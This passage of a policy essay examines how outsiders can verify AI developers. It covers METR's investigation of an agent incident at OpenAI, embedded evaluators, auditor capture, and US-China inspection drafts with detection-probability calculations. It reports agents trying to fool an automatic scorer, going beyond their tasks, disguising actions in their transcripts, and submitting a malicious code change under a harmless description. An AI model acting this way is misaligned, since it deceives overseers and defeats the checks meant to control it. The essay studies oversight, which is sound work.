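Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 2 million, one person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would have needed more than 16 years to read them all. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

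GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the analysing agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

The model also made plain mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they had to take much of it on trust. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The investigators did not notice the model lying, but Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that there was no way to confirm that it hadn't.

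Inspectors from a rival state would also have too many transcripts to read themselves, and they would have far less reason to trust the host's model to read them. A model from another developer could reread some of the transcripts, but the host would then have to release them or allow that model onto its systems.

### What the three could and could not conclude

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most were trying to find out how an automatic scorer would grade their test so that they could fool it. The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task, but this rarely stopped them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had successfully disguised in the record, though as far as the investigators could tell, these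 actions were all small trials.

These are uncomfortable findings for OpenAI, which is some evidence that it did not use its redaction rights to protect its reputation.

The investigators could not say whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, what in the training had caused it, or whether the agents would have done something worse if they had needed to. They also could not rule out that they had missed disguised actions. Somebody deciding whether OpenAI's next model is safe would want these answers, so the visit was much more useful for explaining what happened during one week in July than for assessing the danger.

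### Was it independent?

Critics of the terms have mostly objected to how little time and scope they allowed. Axios pointed out that the investigation concentrated on one week, although OpenAI had seen signs of trouble as early as May. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, complained that evaluators got "all of six days" and then had to explain what they had not been allowed to do. Leicht thought the larger fault was that even this much access depended on the company's goodwill.

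The right to redact is a different problem. OpenAI used it to protect what it considered intellectual property. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.

The two sides had a reasonable way of limiting the damage from redactions. They would describe each important redaction in words both accepted, and a statement on the cover would tell readers if they had failed to agree on a description. The statement on the published report says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The chemical weapons rules similarly require inspectors to report how much access they received. Both arrangements let a host withhold information but make it hard to hide that it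 has done so.

As well as influencing redactions, OpenAI commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They wrote in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they were conscious that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in again. These concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

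They reply to the critics that OpenAI was forthcoming, let them into a live investigation, and set "an excellent precedent". That seems partly fair. The public knows much more than it would have learned from OpenAI's own report, and the footnote is unusually candid. But the footnote concerns softened emphasis, which is harder for a reader to check than a stated conclusion.

### The dismissals of October 2026

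On 1 October, five weeks after the report came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not say what the information was or who had received it.

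Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact in the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time. They argued that if conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

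In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

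OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company said that the three employees had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, according to Huo (2026) in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

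The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and OpenAI has not published the details needed to judge. Both sides could be describing the same events, since an employee can have permission to talk to an assessor and still pass on something that a policy forbids, particularly if the policy is vague or the work is urgent.

Such a dispute was possible because employees who deal with inspectors are exposed: every helpful answer they give is also a disclosure. In 1991 Major O'Shea began preparing for Eastern inspectors by listing what American bases had to protect. An AI company could likewise write down, before the visit, what these employees may say and who decides in doubtful cases. Its agreement with the assessor could also let an independent person review any decision to punish one of them for talking.

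Wijk and colleagues relied on nine researchers whom they found forthcoming and collaborative. Korbak and the others say that their former colleagues are now afraid. If that is right, the next investigators could have the same agreement, desks and number of interviews but learn less, because employees would be less open with them.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

METR doesn't sell AI models, so it isn't a commercial rival of the companies that do. The closest such rivals have come to giving each other access was in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on the same day in August.

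The exchange gave testers only slightly more access than a paying customer has. Each company used the other's publicly available models through the standard developer API, with some external safeguards relaxed so that they would not interrupt the tests. Neither company gave the other access to its model weights, training data, unreleased models or internal research.

Even so, both companies learned things worth publishing. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most of the tests, while the older-style GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of whether models invent facts. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made more mistakes. The results suggest that a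 competitor will look for different faults than a developer looks for in its own models. They don't rank the models fairly, because each company had built its tests around its own.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other the same kind of access, and both published their results. The exchange was also easy to separate from the rest of their rivalry. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that it had broken the terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, told TechCrunch that this had nothing to do with the joint tests.

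American competition law limits such exchanges because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Comparing test results on products already on sale carries little risk. The disclosures and promises that matter for slowing AI development would be much riskier. If two companies told each other when their next models were due, or agreed to hold them back, a court might see the safety agreement as a cartel.

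An assessor reduces this difficulty because it can receive confidential material from several competitors and give each of them only its conclusions. METR had already tried this on a larger scale. In May 2026 it published a report on the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, each company gave METR its strongest internal models to study and much unpublished information, and METR counted 44 cases of agents knowingly going against their users' wishes. It's hard to imagine the four companies showing each other as much. But an assessor that passed messages between them about release dates would be helping them break the law indirectly, so a joint slowdown would still need the government's permission.

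### From visitors to embedded evaluators

A visit after an incident comes too late to prevent it, but embedded evaluators would already be there. As Amodei first described them in September 2026, they would check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei cites a precedent from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

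This would be a considerable change from how reviewers usually work. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, the non-public evidence it received consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Anthropic staff decided what to hand over or say in each case. An evaluator with access like an employee's could find things that nobody had thought to mention.

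Anthropic has voluntarily begun to give outside evaluators access. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the commitment as permanent access to the company's safety practices. In November, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements, one of which is embedded evaluators. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without adequate human control, and measures to pace frontier AI development more generally.

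A voluntary promise is weak because the company can change it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to regulate. This objection is a good reason to ask who appoints embedded evaluators, who can dismiss them, and whom they may tell what they find. It doesn't make embedded evaluators a bad idea, and Amodei also wants governments to require them.

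Leicht would have the US government back them. A few people from an outside organisation would sit in the company's cafeteria, read its internal chat and logs, and ask to speak to executives. They would watch the company as a whole, because many dangerous decisions, such as how to set up a training run, come long before there is a product to test. Leicht gives four reasons for using third parties instead of officials:

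- The government doesn't have enough people who can do the work, and the outside organisations do.
- Several departments are fighting over who controls AI policy. Expertise built up in one of them could go to waste if another wins.
- Evaluators already know the companies' staff and habits. If intelligence officials joined an internal chat channel, Leicht expects that it would go quiet.
- Officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. An outside body puts some distance between the government and the people with deep access.

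The evaluators would have no power to stop anything. They would tell officials what they saw, and an official would decide whether to call the company. Leicht admits that this leaves a lot to whichever administration is in office and would prefer a law, but did not expect Congress to pass one in time.

The plan also depends on organisations that are still small. Leicht thinks METR is the closest to being able to do the whole job and that Apollo Research, another evaluator, is making progress towards it, but that it would be unreasonable to rely on any one organisation. Money may be less of an obstacle than it was, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

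### How evaluators get captured

An evaluator who has lunch with the safety team every day may come to share its views. Economists call this capture, and it is a known danger in bank supervision. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim found supervisors who had become too deferential to the banks they worked in.

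An evaluator can be captured even if it cares only about the public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a damaging paragraph in a report is worth 5 to the public and an invitation to the next investigation is worth 20. If the paragraph lowers the chance of that invitation by 30 percentage points, the expected loss to the public is 0.3 × 20 = 6. That is more than the paragraph is worth, so the evaluator will leave it out. The Hugging Face report describes this kind of pressure in a footnote, but says it did not change the report's conclusions.

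If a law guarantees the next visit, the evaluator in this example loses nothing by including the paragraph, and so includes it. Such a mandate is Leicht's main answer to capture, on the grounds that capture is worst while companies choose whether to let anyone in, and that evaluators can be tougher once they have a mandate. Evaluators could still be friends with company staff, so Leicht also suggests rotating them between companies and having more organisations to choose from, and concedes that the government would need some people of its own to oversee them.

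Rotation has a drawback that Leicht doesn't discuss. An evaluator who moves from one company to its competitor still knows the first company's secrets, as an engineer changing jobs does. The companies would probably want a waiting period between postings, which would leave even fewer qualified people available.

### How thorough does an audit have to be?

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and colleagues propose a scale for this with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely a good deal on what the company tells them. At the highest, they verify continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading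 ones. They intend the highest level to be good enough for agreements between states.

The visit to OpenAI looks closest to the first level because it was short and nearly all the evidence came from the host. Embedded evaluators would rank higher because they stay and can look around, but a company that wanted to deceive them could still do sensitive work in a chat channel the evaluators don't know about. A sceptical foreign government would have little reason to believe the evaluators unless they had some of the instruments described earlier, such as independent records of what the chips did.

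Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. Because the audits are mandatory, auditors don't have to please a company to get it to agree to another one. But a company that can choose among several auditors may still prefer a lenient one, so the requirement doesn't by itself make auditors independent. AI also changes a lot in a year, so annual audits would complement embedded evaluators better than they would replace them.

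### Would any of this work with a rival?

Some of this experience should carry over to inspectors from other countries. Inspectors from any country will find that the first set of records is incomplete, that there is too much to read, and that they depend on a few helpful employees. The random check for missing transcripts would work as well for a Chinese inspector as for METR, and so would the rule that a host may withhold a passage but must say that it has done so.

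OpenAI's way of protecting its secrets would not work with a rival's inspectors. It showed the three investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and then controlled what they published. Redaction keeps secrets from a report's readers but not from the inspectors, and OpenAI could accept that because it trusted the investigators not to pass on what they had learned. A company would have to assume that a rival's inspector will report everything to their home government, so it would need to protect its secrets before the inspector looks, through managed access or an information barrier.

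The terms of 2026 are a poor guide to the most that a host would ever concede, because METR had nothing to offer in return except credibility. A rival state can offer access to its own laboratories, and a government might tell its companies to accept a good deal of discomfort in exchange. The rival would still very probably get less than METR did when it came to secrets such as weights and training methods. OpenAI would not let a friendly non-profit run its most important model, so it is unlikely to let Beijing do so.

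They also provide little evidence about a host that has something to hide. OpenAI had disclosed the attack before the investigators arrived, and Anthropic volunteered for embedded evaluators. The Iranian officials who delayed the visit to Parchin were in a very different position, as a developer with an undeclared training run would be. Nobody has yet tested an AI assessor against a company that was trying to deceive it.

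Instead of a friend or a rival, a neutral assessor could work for both the United States and China. It would need staff whom both governments trusted, and it would hold secrets that both governments' spies wanted. METR, which holds much less sensitive information, reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In the other, attackers systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information in either case. An assessor with continuing access to the leading laboratories of both countries would have to expect more capable attackers, and the companies would want to inspect its security before giving it access.

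## What would a first reciprocal agreement contain, and would it warn in time?

Setting up a neutral assessor that both Washington and Beijing trust could take years. Until then, the two governments could send their own inspectors, the usual arrangement in two-party treaties. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties' own inspectors did the checking in about 95 per cent of cases, and an institution such as the OPCW supplied the inspectors in 4.9 per cent. In treaties with many members, institutions supplied them in 47.4 per cent of cases.

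Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a practical reason for the difference. Two governments can arrange visits to each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and an institution's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The figures show what states have done, which isn't always what works best. Washington and Moscow also signed several of the two-party treaties, including SALT I, the INF Treaty and START, so the 95 per cent partly reflects the practice of those two governments.

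Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a treaty with many members to have a new institution that relies mainly on continuous remote monitoring. Institutions have used such monitoring eight or nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors have. An unexplained anomaly in computing would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. They also expect recruitment to be difficult, because inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

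### The inspection articles in MIRI's draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes much further than a first agreement could. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit some existing models already exceed. But its inspection rules are detailed enough to borrow from.

An American and a Chinese inspector working at the facility would both have to approve in writing any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it could start. They could review the code and data there but could not take away data or storage devices. The two countries could also place auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from forbidden research.

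A country facing a challenge inspection would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the chemical weapons rules. Until then, officials could watch the site and search vehicles and people leaving it. Chemical weapons inspectors may not search people. The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspection team, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

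The weak point is that an executive council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the decision to a majority of a 15-member council. The newer rule is probably easier for two great powers to accept, but it makes the right to challenge them nearly worthless. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it.

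Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the technical body would also pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments. This suits the treaty's aim of letting each country judge compliance for itself, but it is nearly the opposite of what Daley recommends. A host that fears spying would have good reason to object.

### A modest draft

The draft below is an illustration that no government has proposed. It is meant to verify the one promise in Daley's modest agreement, which is that each country will declare its large training runs in advance.

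| Clause | Illustrative term | Precedent or proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parties | The United States and China, each acting through one agency with technical staff and authority over its companies | The mismatched delegations at the 2024 talks in Geneva, as a mistake to avoid |
| Declared sites | A register of all large groups of AI chips within 120 days, updated every 90 days | The earlier version of the MIRI treaty |
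| Observers | 30 accredited people from each side, in teams of up to four | Votkinsk for the total, the Stockholm Document for the teams |
| Immunity | The host may send an observer home but may not detain or question one, on the site or on the road | The liaison missions, whose officers had only custom to protect them on the road |
| Notice | 24 hours for a site, two hours for another building on it | The IAEA's Additional Protocol |
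| Quota | 20 visits a year to sites drawn at random, and three challenge inspections that the host can't veto | The MIRI treaty for the 20, the Stockholm Document for the three |
| Exclusions | Offices stay closed. Closed racks stay under a cap on computing capacity, and observers may enter some at random | The test-ban treaty's cap and the chemical convention's random selective access |
| Notes and data | No file or device leaves the site. Both sides sign a short result and keep a copy | The MIRI treaty for the ban, Open Skies for the shared copy |
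| Disputes | An acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days, then political leaders. Visits continue meanwhile | The MIRI treaty for the deadlines, the Standing Consultative Commission for the private talks |
| Expiry | 12 months, renewable if both agree | Portal monitoring under the INF Treaty, which had a fixed term of 13 years |

Two of these clauses conflict, because a host that can't search an observer can't be sure the observer won't leave with a drive in a pocket. One solution is to scan observers for electronic devices at the door of the data hall, with both sides watching, and to protect them from searches everywhere else.

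The register also has to include chips that a party's companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes in a 2026 report that developers from both countries use large amounts of computing in third countries. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on NVIDIA chips in Thailand. Observers would need Thailand's consent to visit a site there.

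Unlike the challenge inspections, the 20 random visits do not require an accusation. The parties would use an incident channel for problems such as a detained observer. An unexplained reading would lead to further disclosure in agreed steps, as Cankaya proposes in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*.

The draft doesn't specify what a government may do once it has proved a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals doesn't cover this either, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. For a first agreement, the natural remedy is to let the injured party stop declaring its own runs and close its sites to observers. That is enough if both sides value what they see at the other's sites.

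### How many visits are enough?

Take a country with 40 declared sites, two of which are breaking the agreement. Observers visit six different sites, drawn at random, and recognise a breach whenever they visit a site that has one. They miss both breaches only if both sites are among the 34 that they don't visit:

(34/40) × (33/39) ≈ 0.72

The chance of visiting at least one breaching site is therefore about 28 per cent. With 20 visits, the chance of missing both is (20/40) × (19/39) ≈ 0.24, so the chance of visiting at least one rises to about 76 per cent.

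That figure covers the whole year. If the 20 visits are evenly spread, five fall in any three months, and observers have only about a 24 per cent chance of visiting a forbidden three-month training run before it ends. They might still find evidence of it later, but by then the developer would have the model.

The calculation also assumes that observers can see the breach once they arrive. If the forbidden work at both sites is in rooms that observers may never enter, they have no chance of finding it, even if they visit all 40 sites every week. No penalty would then deter the host, because it would never face one.

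Now let each site have ten closed rooms, with the forbidden work in one of them, and let observers pick three to enter after they arrive. A visit to a breaching site finds the work 30 per cent of the time. With 20 visits a year, the chance of finding at least one of the two breaches is

0.51 × 0.30 + 0.24 × 0.51 ≈ 0.28

where 0.51 is first the chance of visiting exactly one of the breaching sites and then, by coincidence, the chance of finding at least one breach after visiting both. Twenty visits on these terms are about as good as six visits with nothing closed. If observers may enter five of the ten rooms, the figure is 44 per cent.

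A 28 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter a host that would lose about 2.6 times as much if caught as it would gain if it succeeded. Seven of the ten rooms stay closed on any one visit, and the host can cover equipment in the other three.

Random entry works less well in a data centre than in a chemical plant, because an operator can stop a training job in seconds, before the observers reach the room. The observers would therefore need to inspect the room's records for the previous weeks as well as the racks. The host could give them hashes of those records every day and keep the records themselves in the building, as *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires for all confidential data.

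Random visits also cover only the sites on the register. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to use satellites, infrared sensors, informants and records of chip sales to look for large undeclared data centres. The three challenge inspections would be for any sites the agencies found.

### A clock that runs during a pause

Whether a finding comes in time depends on how soon a cheater can benefit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for a stricter promise than the one in the draft. For 36 months, the two countries in the model stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The leader starts six months ahead.

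If the other country, the follower, cheats, it advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up methods the leader has already developed, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 11 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months, twice its original lag, to draw level with the frozen leader. The response window is those 12 months minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme.

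The window then shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that research capacity grows as the square root of computing capacity. A secret programme that starts in month 24 therefore has 16 times the computing capacity and four times the research capacity of one that starts on the first day. It has the same gap to close but needs only 5.7 months to do so. An observer who compared the two countries' best models would see no change.

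To find out how much monitoring this calls for, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. If the other does, both race and get 1.0. With p as the chance of timely detection, cheating pays no better than cooperating when

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32 per cent. As the window shrinks, inspectors have less time to reach that 32 per cent, so they have to look harder.

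More intensive monitoring costs more, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. In the baseline example, spending 1.5 buys a system that would take 18 months on average to find a continuing violation. That system has a 32 per cent chance of detecting the violation within 6.9 months. The follower's window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

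| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both can support the pause |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never |

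Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer, which gives each country more to lose by ending it. With cheaper monitoring, the limit of 31.8 months is set by the length of the pause. By then, the 36-month pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up, and Gan's game no longer applies.

The last row is the most worrying, since the gap between American and Chinese models has been narrowing. A follower six months behind with equal computing capacity catches up in 4.4 months, less than the 6.9 months the example requires. Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the requirement to about 3.4 months, so a pause could at least begin. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States still has roughly ten times China's AI computing capacity, so this case is some way off.

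### Deterring a cheat and warning of one

The dates are illustrative, since Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and strategic control underlying the payoffs. The model also treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes the frozen frontier. But with Gan's own numbers, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. These choices affect the dates much more than they affect the argument that growing computing power shortens the window.

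In this example, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, which at the start of the pause would cost each country 5.2, against a gain of 1.5. The two countries can therefore justify enough monitoring to deter a rational cheat, but not enough to warn them reliably of a reckless one.

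Gan's model counts the resources that monitoring uses up but leaves out the harm that transparency does to a country's security, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is so rare. If the secrets that inspectors learn lower each country's payoff by even 0.3, however the agreement turns out, only 1.2 is left for monitoring. The shortest acceptable window then rises from 6.9 to 8.6 months, and the limit falls from month 18.9 to about month 12.

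If two of 40 sites are in breach, the draft's 20 random visits a year would produce one finding a year on average, provided no rooms are closed. If observers can enter three of ten closed rooms, the average falls to one finding every 40 months. By Gan's figures, deterrence needs one about every 31 months on the first day of the pause, so that rate is too slow from the start. Entering five of the ten rooms gives one finding every 24 months, which is enough until about month 10 of the pause.

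The agreement in the draft doesn't require anyone to pause, so it should hold more easily than one that does. A country that hides a training run gains less on a rival that is still training than on one that has stopped. But governments that later wanted a pause would probably start from the inspection rules they already had, and those rules would need to get stricter as the pause went on. To keep the same chance of detection within Gan's shrinking window, a quota of 20 visits a year would have to rise to 28 by month 12 and 42 by month 24.

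Because the draft has a 12-month term, the parties must review these numbers before they are badly out of date. They could also quarrel each year, as the members of Open Skies did over their quotas for 2018. A longer term with the increases written in from the start might be safer, if both sides would sign it.

### Testing the checks together first

Before relying on such rules, the two governments could try out the methods on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with methods for measuring nuclear explosions. They had agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but disagreement over how to measure a test's yield held up ratification.

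The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, a system that reads electrical signals from a cable buried about 30 feet from the hole where the bomb explodes. *Soviets Open Nuclear Test Facility to U.S. Scientists*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Soviet officials and many American specialists thought seismographs were good enough. In December 1987, the two governments decided to try the methods side by side. After scientists had visited each other's test sites, teams from both countries measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

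This Joint Verification Experiment required a good deal of access. The Soviets let the Americans bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk and fly military transport aircraft across thousands of miles of Soviet territory. The Nevada test cost $25 million and was conducted solely for the experiment, according to the newspaper article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

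In a statement on the day of the second explosion (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House said the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX, a method its own side had proposed. But the negotiators later agreed on verification rules, and the treaty was ready for ratification in 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the work at the two sites with making this possible, but also describes the experiment as a product of the thaw under Gorbachev. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists.

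*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the experiment as a precedent and concludes that research on verification may be particularly well suited to cooperation between rivals. It also warns that a partner could plant a backdoor in equipment the two sides build together.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a small trial among friendly parties. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them without revealing the data. Harack thinks the hardware behind this is good enough to protect commercial secrets but might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

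Other proposals would build up to inspections in different ways:

- Avellar and Grunewald would use checks on exported American chips to try out methods for wider agreements. This could start soon, but only one side would be inspecting, so it would test the equipment and not the reciprocity.
- The Institute for Progress wants American industry and government to build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders can verify, and to have intelligence agencies try to cheat it. It also suggests using the US-China dialogue to discuss which methods each side would accept.
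- Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts trial inspections last of five phases, after years of shared standards, and would limit them to randomly chosen chips or racks. Belfield expects the agency running them to consist of American allies, without China.

A reciprocal trial could come much earlier than Belfield suggests if it involved nothing worth stealing. Each country could fill a hall with older chips and run a mix of permitted and forbidden jobs on published models. The visiting team would try to identify the forbidden ones, and then the two sides would swap roles. They would learn how often the method misses violations and raises false alarms, and their engineers would get to know each other before the first real dispute.

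In 1988 the two sides already had a limit and disagreed only about how to measure compliance with it. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit for AI, so even a successful trial would only give them a method for checking a limit they have yet to set.
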